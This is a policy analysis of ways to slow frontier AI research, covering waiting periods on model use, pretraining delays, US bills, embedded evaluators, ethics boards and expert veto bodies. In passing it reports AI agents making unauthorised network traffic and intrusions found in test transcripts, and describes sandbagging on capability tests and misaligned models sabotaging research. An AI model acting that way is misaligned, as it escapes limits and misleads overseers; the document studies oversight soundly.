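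In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested a stricter version, in which developers could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The group saw it as an advantage that the rule would have little effect if AI contributes little to research. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast would therefore give up little by accepting it, while people who fear it would get a strong limit in the case that worries them. The wait would also let the public use a model before the developer's own researchers could use it to build another, reversing the usual order. And it would delay a misaligned model's chance to sabotage research or influence the design of its successor.

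It can be unclear when training ended, because developers can keep improving a model in small steps, none of which makes it "significantly" more capable, until the total change is large. They might also describe capabilities work as safety work, as they could under a compute cap. If the law covers only frontier developers, a small company outside it could buy access to the new model, use it to do AI research and sell the results to a large one. A workable rule would have to cover research that developers buy as well as research they do themselves.

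The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn, after some trial and error, to recognise AI research in the records of a model's use. It would keep the exemption for safety work only if companies did not abuse it.

### How much delay each measure buys

Lifland published estimates of these delays on 1 December, the day after Amodei's essay, using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up AI research. The estimates use two milestones. The first is when AI matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research, and the second is when it can automate nearly all white-collar work.

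| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | No separate estimate |

Each figure is the median of a wide range of outcomes. For the legal waiting period, Lifland assumed that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. He calls these assumptions generous. Congress is unlikely to pass anything by January, and Amodei's version covers only significantly better models, so the real effect would probably be smaller unless officials used their power to lengthen the wait. The 14-day figures assume that the developer keeps the rule throughout the period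 of rapid progress, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. No waiting period has existed long enough for anyone to compare these estimates with what happened.

A simple calculation shows why a wait of 60 days does not delay progress by 60 days each time. During the wait, researchers continue with the previous model. If the new model would make research *r* times as fast, a wait of *W* days costs

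delay = *W* × (1 − 1/*r*).

If the new model would double the speed of research, a 60-day wait delays research by 30 days, because the developer does in 60 days what it could have done in 30 with the model. If the new model would make research four times as fast, the same wait causes a 45-day delay. This calculation is much simpler than the AI Futures model, but it explains two features of the estimates. A wait causes a longer delay as AI contributes more to research. The wait also applies to each new model, so the second milestone is delayed longer than the first.

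A delay to pretraining does much less. A six-week delay causes a loss of only two or three days, about 5 to 7 percent of the time the run spends on hold, mainly because smaller-scale research continues, partly on chips that the postponed run would have used. The model that arrives late is therefore probably better than the one that would have arrived earlier.

AI models also keep doing research while a training run is postponed. According to Diario TI, METR found that Anthropic's capabilities had grown almost twice as fast over the past year, mainly because the company used its own AI. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons, so outsiders cannot check how large this effect is. If METR is right, postponing one run does not affect the main source of the acceleration, whereas a waiting period limits it directly.

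Pretraining is also only one source of progress. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's published perplexity results show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of the gains came from post-training. This is weaker evidence for 2026, because the same results show pretraining improving quickly again since GPT-5.3. Lifland believes his model slightly underestimates the effect of a pretraining delay.

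These figures measure only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. They leave out any benefit from the safety and security work that Anthropic does during its six weeks.

### Bills in Congress and orders in the states

The strongest proposal before Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the bill would pause work on AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that a new secretary of AI would adjust every year. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy unreleased ones. The ban on modification would therefore cover post-training. It could also stop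 a developer from retraining a released model to refuse dangerous requests, so the bill would need an exception for safety repairs.

The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) also reports that the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, alter it or disable it. The bill also calls for international agreements to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

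A separate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214 and H.R. 9442), would bar companies from building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States. It covers sites above 20 megawatts with the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI work, as well as sites that develop or run AI models at scale. The freeze would last until Congress passed laws that, among other things, required federal approval of AI products, protected electricity customers and gave communities a veto over each site. These details come from *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), an opinion article that strongly opposes both bills.

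The construction bill would not stop anyone from training a model in an existing data centre, and a developer that could no longer expand might move chips from customers to research. Over time, though, the freeze would limit the growth of computing power and stop a percentage cap from loosening as companies built more. It would also affect hospitals, banks and other users of AI that have no part in frontier research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Tim Fist, Saif Khan and colleagues consider broad bans on data centres an example of poorly reasoned policy. They would prefer to set thresholds for dangerous automated research in advance and, if AI passes one, give companies incentives to move resources to safer work.

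Neither bill is close to becoming law. Heffernan wrote in early November that the superintelligence bill had 12 House co-sponsors, all Democrats, and that neither version had received a hearing or a vote. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which improves the prospects for hearings. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that leading and incoming House Democrats called in mid-November for a national moratorium on new AI data centres. But The Business Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that President Trump opposes broad restrictions. Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, and Democrats hold far fewer Senate seats than that. Amodei's waiting period is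 not yet a bill, only part of what he calls an early outline.

States have moved faster, but only on construction. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced a one-year moratorium on data centres, according to *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, an article by campaigners that Common Dreams published in October. Texas's incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, intends to halt new projects until the state adopts safeguards for residents, according to UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*, which relays a report in The Guardian. A halt in Texas would matter more because, as Heffernan notes, the research firm SemiAnalysis expects the state to host nearly 30 percent of the American data-centre capacity due to open in 2028. Voters elsewhere approved dozens of local restrictions in November. These measures respond mainly to electricity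 prices, water use and pollution, and a developer can comply by building in another state.

### What enforcement would need

Officials would first have to know where the chips are. Frontier research needs large numbers of advanced chips from a very specific supply chain. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes this as a significant source of leverage for governments. The November rule on rented chips shows how officials might track them. Data-centre operators that do not answer questions about their customers risk being treated as violators, and some exporters must report their shipments every month. The rule applies to data centres abroad, so a domestic limit would need similar reports from American chip sellers and data-centre operators, including companies that rent computing power to developers.

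Because records show who owns the chips but not what they are being used for, the AI Futures Project would rely on embedded evaluators, whom it calls auditors, to check that the computing power reported as customer use really served customers and that nobody trained on the resulting data. If a law relied on capability measurements, auditors would also have to look for sandbagging, which means training a model to do badly on a test to escape a stricter limit. The group thinks auditors could detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether a hidden ability appears. It suggests that if penalties were very severe, interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to verify the main numbers.

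Under the superintelligence bill, policymaking staff at AI companies who recklessly broke the pause could face up to 20 years in prison. Heffernan adds that under general federal law the fine could reach $250,000 for an individual, or twice the gain or loss. Companies could lose their federal charter, intellectual property and other assets. Such severe penalties matter because an ordinary fine would be small compared with the value of getting ahead. They could also make courts cautious where the law is vague, which is another reason to define the forbidden work by dates and chips rather than intentions.

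The AI Futures Project believes the government could require a slowdown immediately, with little preparation, although some versions may need approval from Congress. Fist and colleagues think their preferred strategy would be impossible without preparation now. These views are compatible, because a complete halt is easier to check than a fine distinction between kinds of research. Legal authority is a separate obstacle. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industrial output, exists to increase production, and that courts would probably not allow its use to reduce it. The reader also estimates that writing an ordinary regulation takes 12 to 24 months. The Commerce Department's rule on rented chips took effect three days after it was published, but export controls give the department unusual freedom to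 act quickly. A statute would give a domestic pause a more secure legal basis.

The law must also specify how the restraint ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that a limit on computing power leads to rapid progress later if the limit disappears suddenly and developers can then catch up with where they would have been. If companies keep buying chips during a one-year pause, they can train much larger models when it ends and use a year's worth of stored ideas, so the most dangerous period could arrive suddenly. Raising a cap in small steps avoids this. The AI Futures Project considers the problem less serious for a national slowdown than for a long international one, because less unused computing power would build up.

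The superintelligence bill ends its pause when officials finish setting up a department, whether or not the models have become safer. A president who opposed the pause could staff the department quickly and issue weak rules, while one who neglected the department could leave the pause in place for years. A condition tied to the research itself would be better, such as a published list of monitoring tests that a model must pass before the cap rises. But researchers have not agreed on those tests, so Congress would probably also need to set a date for reviewing the pause.

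## The case for ethicists and evaluators inside the companies

Enforcing a legal speed limit on AI research requires someone who can tell safety work from capabilities work in a developer's records, and confirming a voluntary delay requires someone who saw the original schedule. Both jobs require people inside the company. Supporters of placing ethicists and evaluators there think they can also notice a danger and raise it early enough for the company to change course.

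### What insiders can catch

Most frontier AI research happens inside the companies developing it, so outsiders struggle to tell even how fast it is moving. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, made this point in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). While an official who licenses releases sees a finished model, an ethicist or evaluator inside the company can question a training environment before a model uses it, or ask why a group of agents has an internet connection. A company can appoint such staff without waiting for Congress, China or an agreement with its competitors.

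Appointing ethicists and evaluators costs a company much less than a delay. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, AI companies present outside evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing it down. This appeals to a company worried about its lead, but it also means that evaluators slow research only if somebody acts on their findings.

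Insiders can also overlook a danger in evidence they already have. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Anthropic discovered its own models' intrusions only when it searched about 141,000 test transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. The value of insiders therefore depends on whether someone has the time and the duty to examine such evidence.

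### Who sees what, and who can stop it

A company can give this job to ethicists on its research teams, an ethics or safety board, an internal audit department or embedded evaluators. The table shows what each normally sees and can stop.

| Arrangement | What they normally see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists on research teams | Their own team's plans, discussions and early results | Nothing formally, though they can object, refuse to take part or go to senior managers |
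| Ethics or safety board | Whatever managers send it, usually before a major decision | Anything from nothing to a release, depending on its charter |
| Internal audit department | Records from any department it chooses to examine | Nothing directly, but it reports to directors who can |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Nearly what an employee sees, apart from agreed exclusions | Nothing, but they can publish their findings |

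An ethicist on a research team is present while the team is still planning its work. At Anthropic, for example, the philosopher Amanda Askell has led the work on Claude's character, so her judgements shape what the company trains the model to do. But a team ethicist usually reports to a manager who wants the project finished, and a company can overrule or dismiss its own staff. Training in ethics also does not teach people to spot a badly isolated test environment, so the team would need a security specialist too.

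Internal auditors check whether other departments' controls work, and they report to the board of directors rather than to the managers they examine. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) points out that directors need this help because many work part-time and rely on what management tells them. At Anthropic, an internal auditor could check whether staff had kept to the 14-day waiting period, but not whether 14 days was long enough.

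### Designing a board

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices: its duties, its legal form, its members, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and its resources.

An ethics board could advise directors, oversee releases, help with risk assessments or review how the company manages risk. Advice on research priorities comes earliest, before the company has committed money to a particular model. The board could warn directors against improving capabilities faster than safety measures, but they are usually free to ignore its advice. Other teams may also assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the board to do it for them.

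An external board is a separate legal entity, such as a non-profit, that works for the company under a contract. An internal board is part of the company. Managers have a harder time replacing external board members who annoy them, but an internal board can more easily see confidential work.

In 2019 Google closed its external AI council a week after announcing it, because of opposition to some of the members it had chosen. Lack of expertise is a less visible problem. Schuett and colleagues think that most members of an ethics board would lack the specialised knowledge needed to review risk management, and that a part-time board might not have time to do it properly.

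Some boards make binding decisions, while others only advise. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on what stays on Facebook and Instagram. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an advisory ethics board. Nine of its eleven members resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The resignations drew attention to the plan but left the board with only two members.

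Managers can easily weaken a board that depends on them for its budget and information. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board in 2019 so that the company could not cut off the money after an unwelcome decision. An AI safety board would also need staff who could run their own tests.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a working example of a board with some binding power. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, its members included Sam Altman, whose decisions it was supposed to examine. He left that September, when OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee of the board under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The company's leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and it can delay a release until they have dealt with its concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys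 general of Delaware and California to keep the committee under its non-profit parent. Kolter sits on the non-profit's board but attends the for-profit company's board meetings only as an observer.

This design gives the power to stop a release to people whom the public can identify and who are somewhat removed from commercial pressure. But it does not directly cover training or internal deployment, and outsiders cannot tell how the committee uses its power. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

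### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In making his commitment in September 2026, Amodei said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. In *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. Ideas under discussion included having company staff observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

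Anthropic set out its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six employees of METR, a non-profit evaluation organisation, received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture, or internal design.

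Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance, and METR can publicly criticise a redaction without revealing the hidden information. METR must also protect Anthropic's secrets within its own organisation. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

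As of mid-October, METR was the only organisation with this level of access. Evaluators in Anthropic's middle tier see less but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. One of them, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

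Anthropic says a good evaluator needs expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. METR largely meets the independence condition. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access and free use of their models. The independence of Accenture, whose AI business Faculty is another of Anthropic's evaluators, is less clear. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing safeguards together. An evaluator with that much at stake in a partnership has a reason to avoid embarrassing its partner. Critics of private auditors compare this to the conflicts of interest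 that arise when accounting firms audit their own clients.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. It had not presented a plan for embedded evaluators when Tom's Hardware wrote in October, but by early December it had announced "at least some form of embedded evaluators", according to thezvi's *AI #197*.

### How far the bank comparison holds

Anthropic justifies its arrangement with the same comparison to bank supervision that Amodei made. A big bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place resident examiners there to spot trouble before it reaches the public. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

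In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs contrasts METR's six people with the examiners at large banks, who have whole teams, rotating staff and decades of experience. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, so that some things will go unreviewed. Krell calls the arrangement a pilot and wants more evaluators as the models become more capable. His company sells security services, but his concern about staffing is supported by the fact that METR's people also have to design their own tests.

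The other difference is legal power. American bank examiners work for government agencies that can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. A bank does not choose its examiners and cannot send them away, whereas Anthropic chose METR, whose position rests on a contract. However, Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision also began as an agreement among banks and became binding law only later. Amodei wants AI to follow a similar path, and embedded evaluators are one of the five elements of the law he proposed in his November essay.

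### Is it really an employee's access?

Zvi Mowshowitz called the original promise excellent but wrote in thezvi on 2 December that it had "not entirely survived contact with reality". He thinks that developers are doing good things by letting evaluators in, but that they have intellectual property to hide, which makes full access expensive and inconvenient.

Excluding model architecture could affect safety judgements. Suppose a new design lets a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people cannot read. An evaluator who sees only the model's answers and test scores might not know that monitoring had become harder. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after an internal check, when the stakes justify it. But the company would still judge when an evaluator needs them, and evaluators may not know what to ask for.

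METR's access has nevertheless grown quickly. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a note on its early work, said that METR had no formal access arrangements with any developer. When METR first reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it had a version with five passages that the public could not see, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. For two reports published on 5 November, it had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees. McCandlish said this work began well before the embedding and was separate from it, so the reports show what deep access can achieve but not yet what the six embedded evaluators will do with theirs.

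METR could publish its main conclusions, including that Anthropic's speed had roughly doubled. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). McCandlish argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could also give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

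McCandlish's argument is stronger when rival countries have not agreed to similar restraints, because a Chinese developer could use a detailed account of what speeds up Anthropic's research. But the argument also suits a company that wants to hide its methods from American competitors, and a reader cannot tell which motive explains a given redaction. METR partly solved this problem by listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

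In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this disagreement, which is good evidence that the company does not control its evaluators' conclusions. However, METR had no power to make Anthropic treat the threshold as crossed, so the publication does not show that evaluators can restrain the company.

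### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from six American technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains. It fits on a single page and describes four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevents them from hacking into other systems.
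- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Unlike OpenAI's committee, the accord covers training as well as releases. It also commits the largest American developers at the same time, so none bears the cost of auditors alone. No Chinese developer has signed it.

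The auditor's task is narrow, however. The text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), calls for assessments of whether the controls "are operating as intended". A monitoring system that a company intends to review one agent session in a thousand passes if it does so. The text does not call for the auditor to judge whether a model is too dangerous to train.

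The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. The government did not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing". The signatories acknowledged that it might later make sense to turn these steps into law.

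### A harder test

The binding test set by Rosenbacke and colleagues requires a named person, a date, a number and a tested stop, and is harder to pass than the accord. They think a company that has never stopped anything should say so rather than describe a process. Readers should not treat the number of stops as a score. The researchers consider the most informative number to be how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them.

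One proposal is for developers to keep a record of each consequential decision, written before anyone acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse the decision. What happened afterwards would be added later. A supervisor with the authority to stop the work would read the whole record, while the public would see a summary without the objectors' names. If an executive overrode a warning, the summary would name the executive.

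The authors also want each developer to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. Suppose a company finishes a better model every 8 weeks, and its only team of evaluators needs 12 weeks to assess each one. The first assessment arrives 12 weeks after its model, the second 16 and the third 20. Publishing both figures would show, before anything went wrong, that the company needs more evaluators or fewer models.

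By this test, Anthropic's arrangement with METR has a date, but it gives neither METR nor any named Anthropic employee a power to stop work that others have seen used. OpenAI's committee has a named chairman, a date and a formal power to delay releases, but no published number. Under the accord, each company would have a committee that might not publish anything.

A company could start publishing such records without waiting for its rivals. They would show who makes decisions and how, but not how to build a better model, so a Chinese competitor would gain little from reading them. Almost all of the fifty older safety mechanisms the paper compares, such as the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota production line, began as a single rule that one party adopted alone. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a list of mechanisms that survived leaves out the single rules that failed.

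### Protecting staff who report dangers

Employees often know about dangers that managers would rather keep quiet. Schuett and colleagues give the example of an engineer who finds a severe safety flaw in a model. The head of research wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire anyone who speaks up. They suggest that an ethics board could act as a trusted contact. Because the board already has a duty of confidentiality, an employee could show it material that would be dangerous to publish. But staff would have to know and trust the board, and at least one board member would need experience with whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues find the idea promising but warn that mishandling a case could easily make things worse.

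Some employees already speak publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, has put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above ten percent. He has also said that the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and he stayed in his job. But giving a general opinion is much safer than revealing a test result that the company considers a trade secret.

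California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or someone in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and tell the employee every month what they have done about the report.

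The law's main gap is that it covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem may have to rely on general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and a serious danger may not be illegal. Embedded evaluators probably fall outside the California law too, since they work for another organization. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025, would extend protection to contractors.

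### Turning a warning into a stop

Embedded evaluators would restrain research much more if their contracts let them interrupt it briefly. Suppose a developer allowed METR's team to suspend capabilities researchers' access to a new model for three days if usage records showed that the researchers had broken the waiting period. A named executive would then have to answer the finding in writing before access resumed. Even ten false alarms a year would stop only one kind of work for a total of about a month, a small disruption compared with a legal moratorium. The evaluators could test the power once a quarter so that everyone knew it worked.

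The evaluators also need somewhere to send evidence that the company will not let them publish. A government office with secure facilities could read the full version of METR's November reports without revealing details that would help competitors. Directors could do part of this job, but their duty to shareholders gives them a reason to keep quiet.

Chinese participation matters less for evaluators than for a long pause, because a company can keep evaluators for years without losing much of its lead. They cannot, however, prevent an accident at a Chinese developer. The more immediate problem is that a company can end an evaluator's contract when the evaluator becomes inconvenient. That threat would largely disappear if the law required evaluators, as Amodei proposes, and someone other than the company chose them.

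## The case for an expert body that can approve or block research

An evaluator inside a company can warn its managers and sometimes the public, but the managers still decide whether the research goes ahead, and they have to consider investors, employees and competitors' upcoming models. Supporters of an expert review body would give that decision to specialists whose pay does not depend on whether they approve the research.

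Proposals for such a body predate today's AI models. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's survey of proposals for controlling highly capable AI, discusses review boards for AI research modelled on the university committees that approve experiments on people. It also cites the American judge Richard Posner, who wanted a federal board to examine research in dangerous fields and forbid any project that created an undue risk to human survival. University researchers who ignore their committee can lose their grants, but frontier developers raise money from investors, so a board that reviewed their work would need another way to enforce a refusal.

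### What makes a veto real

Most ethical review of AI produces documents and rarely stops anything. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines why, with the military use of AI research as its case. Responsibility spreads along a chain of researchers, universities, funders and procurement officers, so nobody has both the duty and the authority to refuse. An institution that refuses alone loses out while less careful competitors gain. A written risk assessment can also substitute for changing a decision, because it lets everyone feel they have dealt with the problem.

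A simple model in the paper puts numbers on this. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is

*ρ* = *α*ⁿ⁻¹ / *n*,

where *n* is the number of links in the chain and *α* is the chance that each of the others cooperates. With six links and a 95 percent chance, *ρ* is 0.95⁵ / 6, or about 0.13. Each institution also chooses a level of restraint *r* between 0 and 1. With the paper's default values, its payoff is

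0.8(1 − *r*)*s* + 0.3*r* − 0.6*r*²,

where *s* is the average restraint of its competitors. The first term is the business it gains by holding back less, the second is the reputation it earns by holding back, and the third is the cost of doing so. The payoff is highest where 0.3 − 0.8*s* − 1.2*r* = 0. If every institution reasons the same way, *r* equals *s* and both settle at 0.15. Multiplying the two results shows that even perfect paperwork prevents only about 2 percent of the harm.

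The researchers assume that a binding veto raises *ρ* to 1 and restraint to whatever level the veto enforces. The model therefore describes what a working veto would achieve but gives no evidence that one would work. Its default values are not measurements.

Sahoo and colleagues draw more useful conditions from nuclear inspections, medical research boards and export controls. A veto must be binding and come while the project can still change course. Its triggers must be set in advance. A group should make the decision, the losing side should be able to appeal, and nobody should face retaliation for refusing. Penalties should be automatic, because officials with discretion may choose not to punish a powerful organisation.

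The researchers would also give the people who bear the consequences an equal vote with the technical experts. A frontier AI accident could harm anyone, which suggests including lay members. They have no career in the industry to protect, but they would depend on the specialists to explain the evidence.

Sahoo and colleagues limit the veto to the transfer and use of research, leaving inquiry and publication free. Blocking a training run goes further, but it is easier to defend than blocking most science because a large run is also an industrial operation that produces a system the company can use immediately. Requiring approval for the thousands of small experiments that come first is harder to justify, and no panel could read that many applications.

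### When the body decides

Before training, the body can judge only a plan. It could examine the previous model's test results, the planned amount of computation, the protection of the weights, and the conditions under which staff would stop the run. The developer loses little if the body refuses at this point. The body could also grant permission in stages, letting the developer train to an agreed point, test the partly trained model and then apply to continue.

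The best stage for limiting recursive self-improvement is just before internal deployment, when testers can examine the model but it has not started to help build its successor. But a refusal at this stage would waste the developer's large investment in training, so reviewers would face more pressure to approve. The body would also need evaluators embedded at the developer, because outsiders cannot see when staff begin using a model.

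Requiring approval before release does little to slow research, but it can cover foreign developers. The United States could refuse to let a Chinese company sell a model to Americans, but it cannot require a license for a training run in Hangzhou. Unless rivals join in, reviewing work earlier slows domestic research more but covers fewer of the world's developers.

### Who decides

A state agency can pay its staff from public funds and show them classified information about weapons. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, because there are only about five frontier developers, a government assessor could work faster and more independently than a new market of private assessors. But an agency is exposed to politics, since a president can replace its head or direct it to focus on a company the president dislikes.

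Licensed private auditors can pay salaries closer to industry levels, and several can work at once. But developers may hire whichever auditor demands least, which Anthropic (2026) calls "evaluator shopping" in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The company suggests that the government rate auditors on the rigour of their public reasoning and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

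A panel tied to funding needs little or no new law. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that agencies such as the US National Science Foundation could make a review committee a condition of their grants. That would work for universities, but Anthropic has no comparable grant to lose, and it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares in November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A government could also make its AI purchases conditional on review, but a developer that earned enough elsewhere could forgo those sales.

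### Doubt, delay and appeal

When the evidence is unclear, as it usually is in frontier AI, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the law allows a training run only if the chance of disaster is below 1 in 100, and experts' honest estimates range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. The body would refuse the run if the developer had to prove it safe, because the chance might be 1 in 20, but would have to allow it if officials had to prove it dangerous, because the chance might be 1 in 1,000. Medicines regulators put the burden on the company, while most of the American AI bills put it on the government.

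The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a proposed framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to evaluate each model before release but would not let it block a release. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to evaluate models on time.

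Suppose five developers apply in the same week to a body that can review two models at a time and needs 60 days for each pair. If silence after 60 days counts as approval, three of the five models go ahead unreviewed, and developers gain by applying when the body is busy. If silence counts as refusal, two developers wait 120 days and the last waits 180, though they may have done nothing wrong. Those delays would give companies a reason to support a larger budget for the body. Congress could use both rules, treating silence as refusal only for models above a high capability threshold.

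Appeals protect developers from mistaken or politically motivated refusals, but if an appeal suspended the refusal, a company could finish training before the court ruled. A fair procedure therefore keeps the refusal in force during the appeal and requires the court to decide quickly. If only developers can appeal, wrongful approvals go uncorrected, so Congress could also let the evaluator who examined the model appeal.

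### What the American proposals could stop

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, compared frontier models to aeroplanes, which need safety approval from the Federal Aviation Administration. It proposed that a government agency or authorised private organisation test each model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block or reverse a model's release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that his ideas went far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington.

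Under Anthropic's framework of the same month, the government agency could act if the developer had not published the required documents, if its evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The remedies include fines, a ban on deploying further models and limits on access to existing ones, but not a halt to training.

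One optional safeguard in the framework would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. If a qualified private evaluator had enough time to assess a model and judged it safe, a government scientist who thought it dangerous could not block it. The veto would then depend on the evaluator, so how the evaluator is chosen would be especially important.

The government also showed that month that it could block models without an expert body. Export controls forced Anthropic to halt access to two of its models on 12 June, and it restored access on 1 July after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The administration also asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes the result as a de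 facto licensing scheme. Export-control law covers foreign access, so it is a poor substitute for expert judgement of safety. These events weaken the argument that a review body would introduce government vetoes into a free market, because the government already has a cruder veto.

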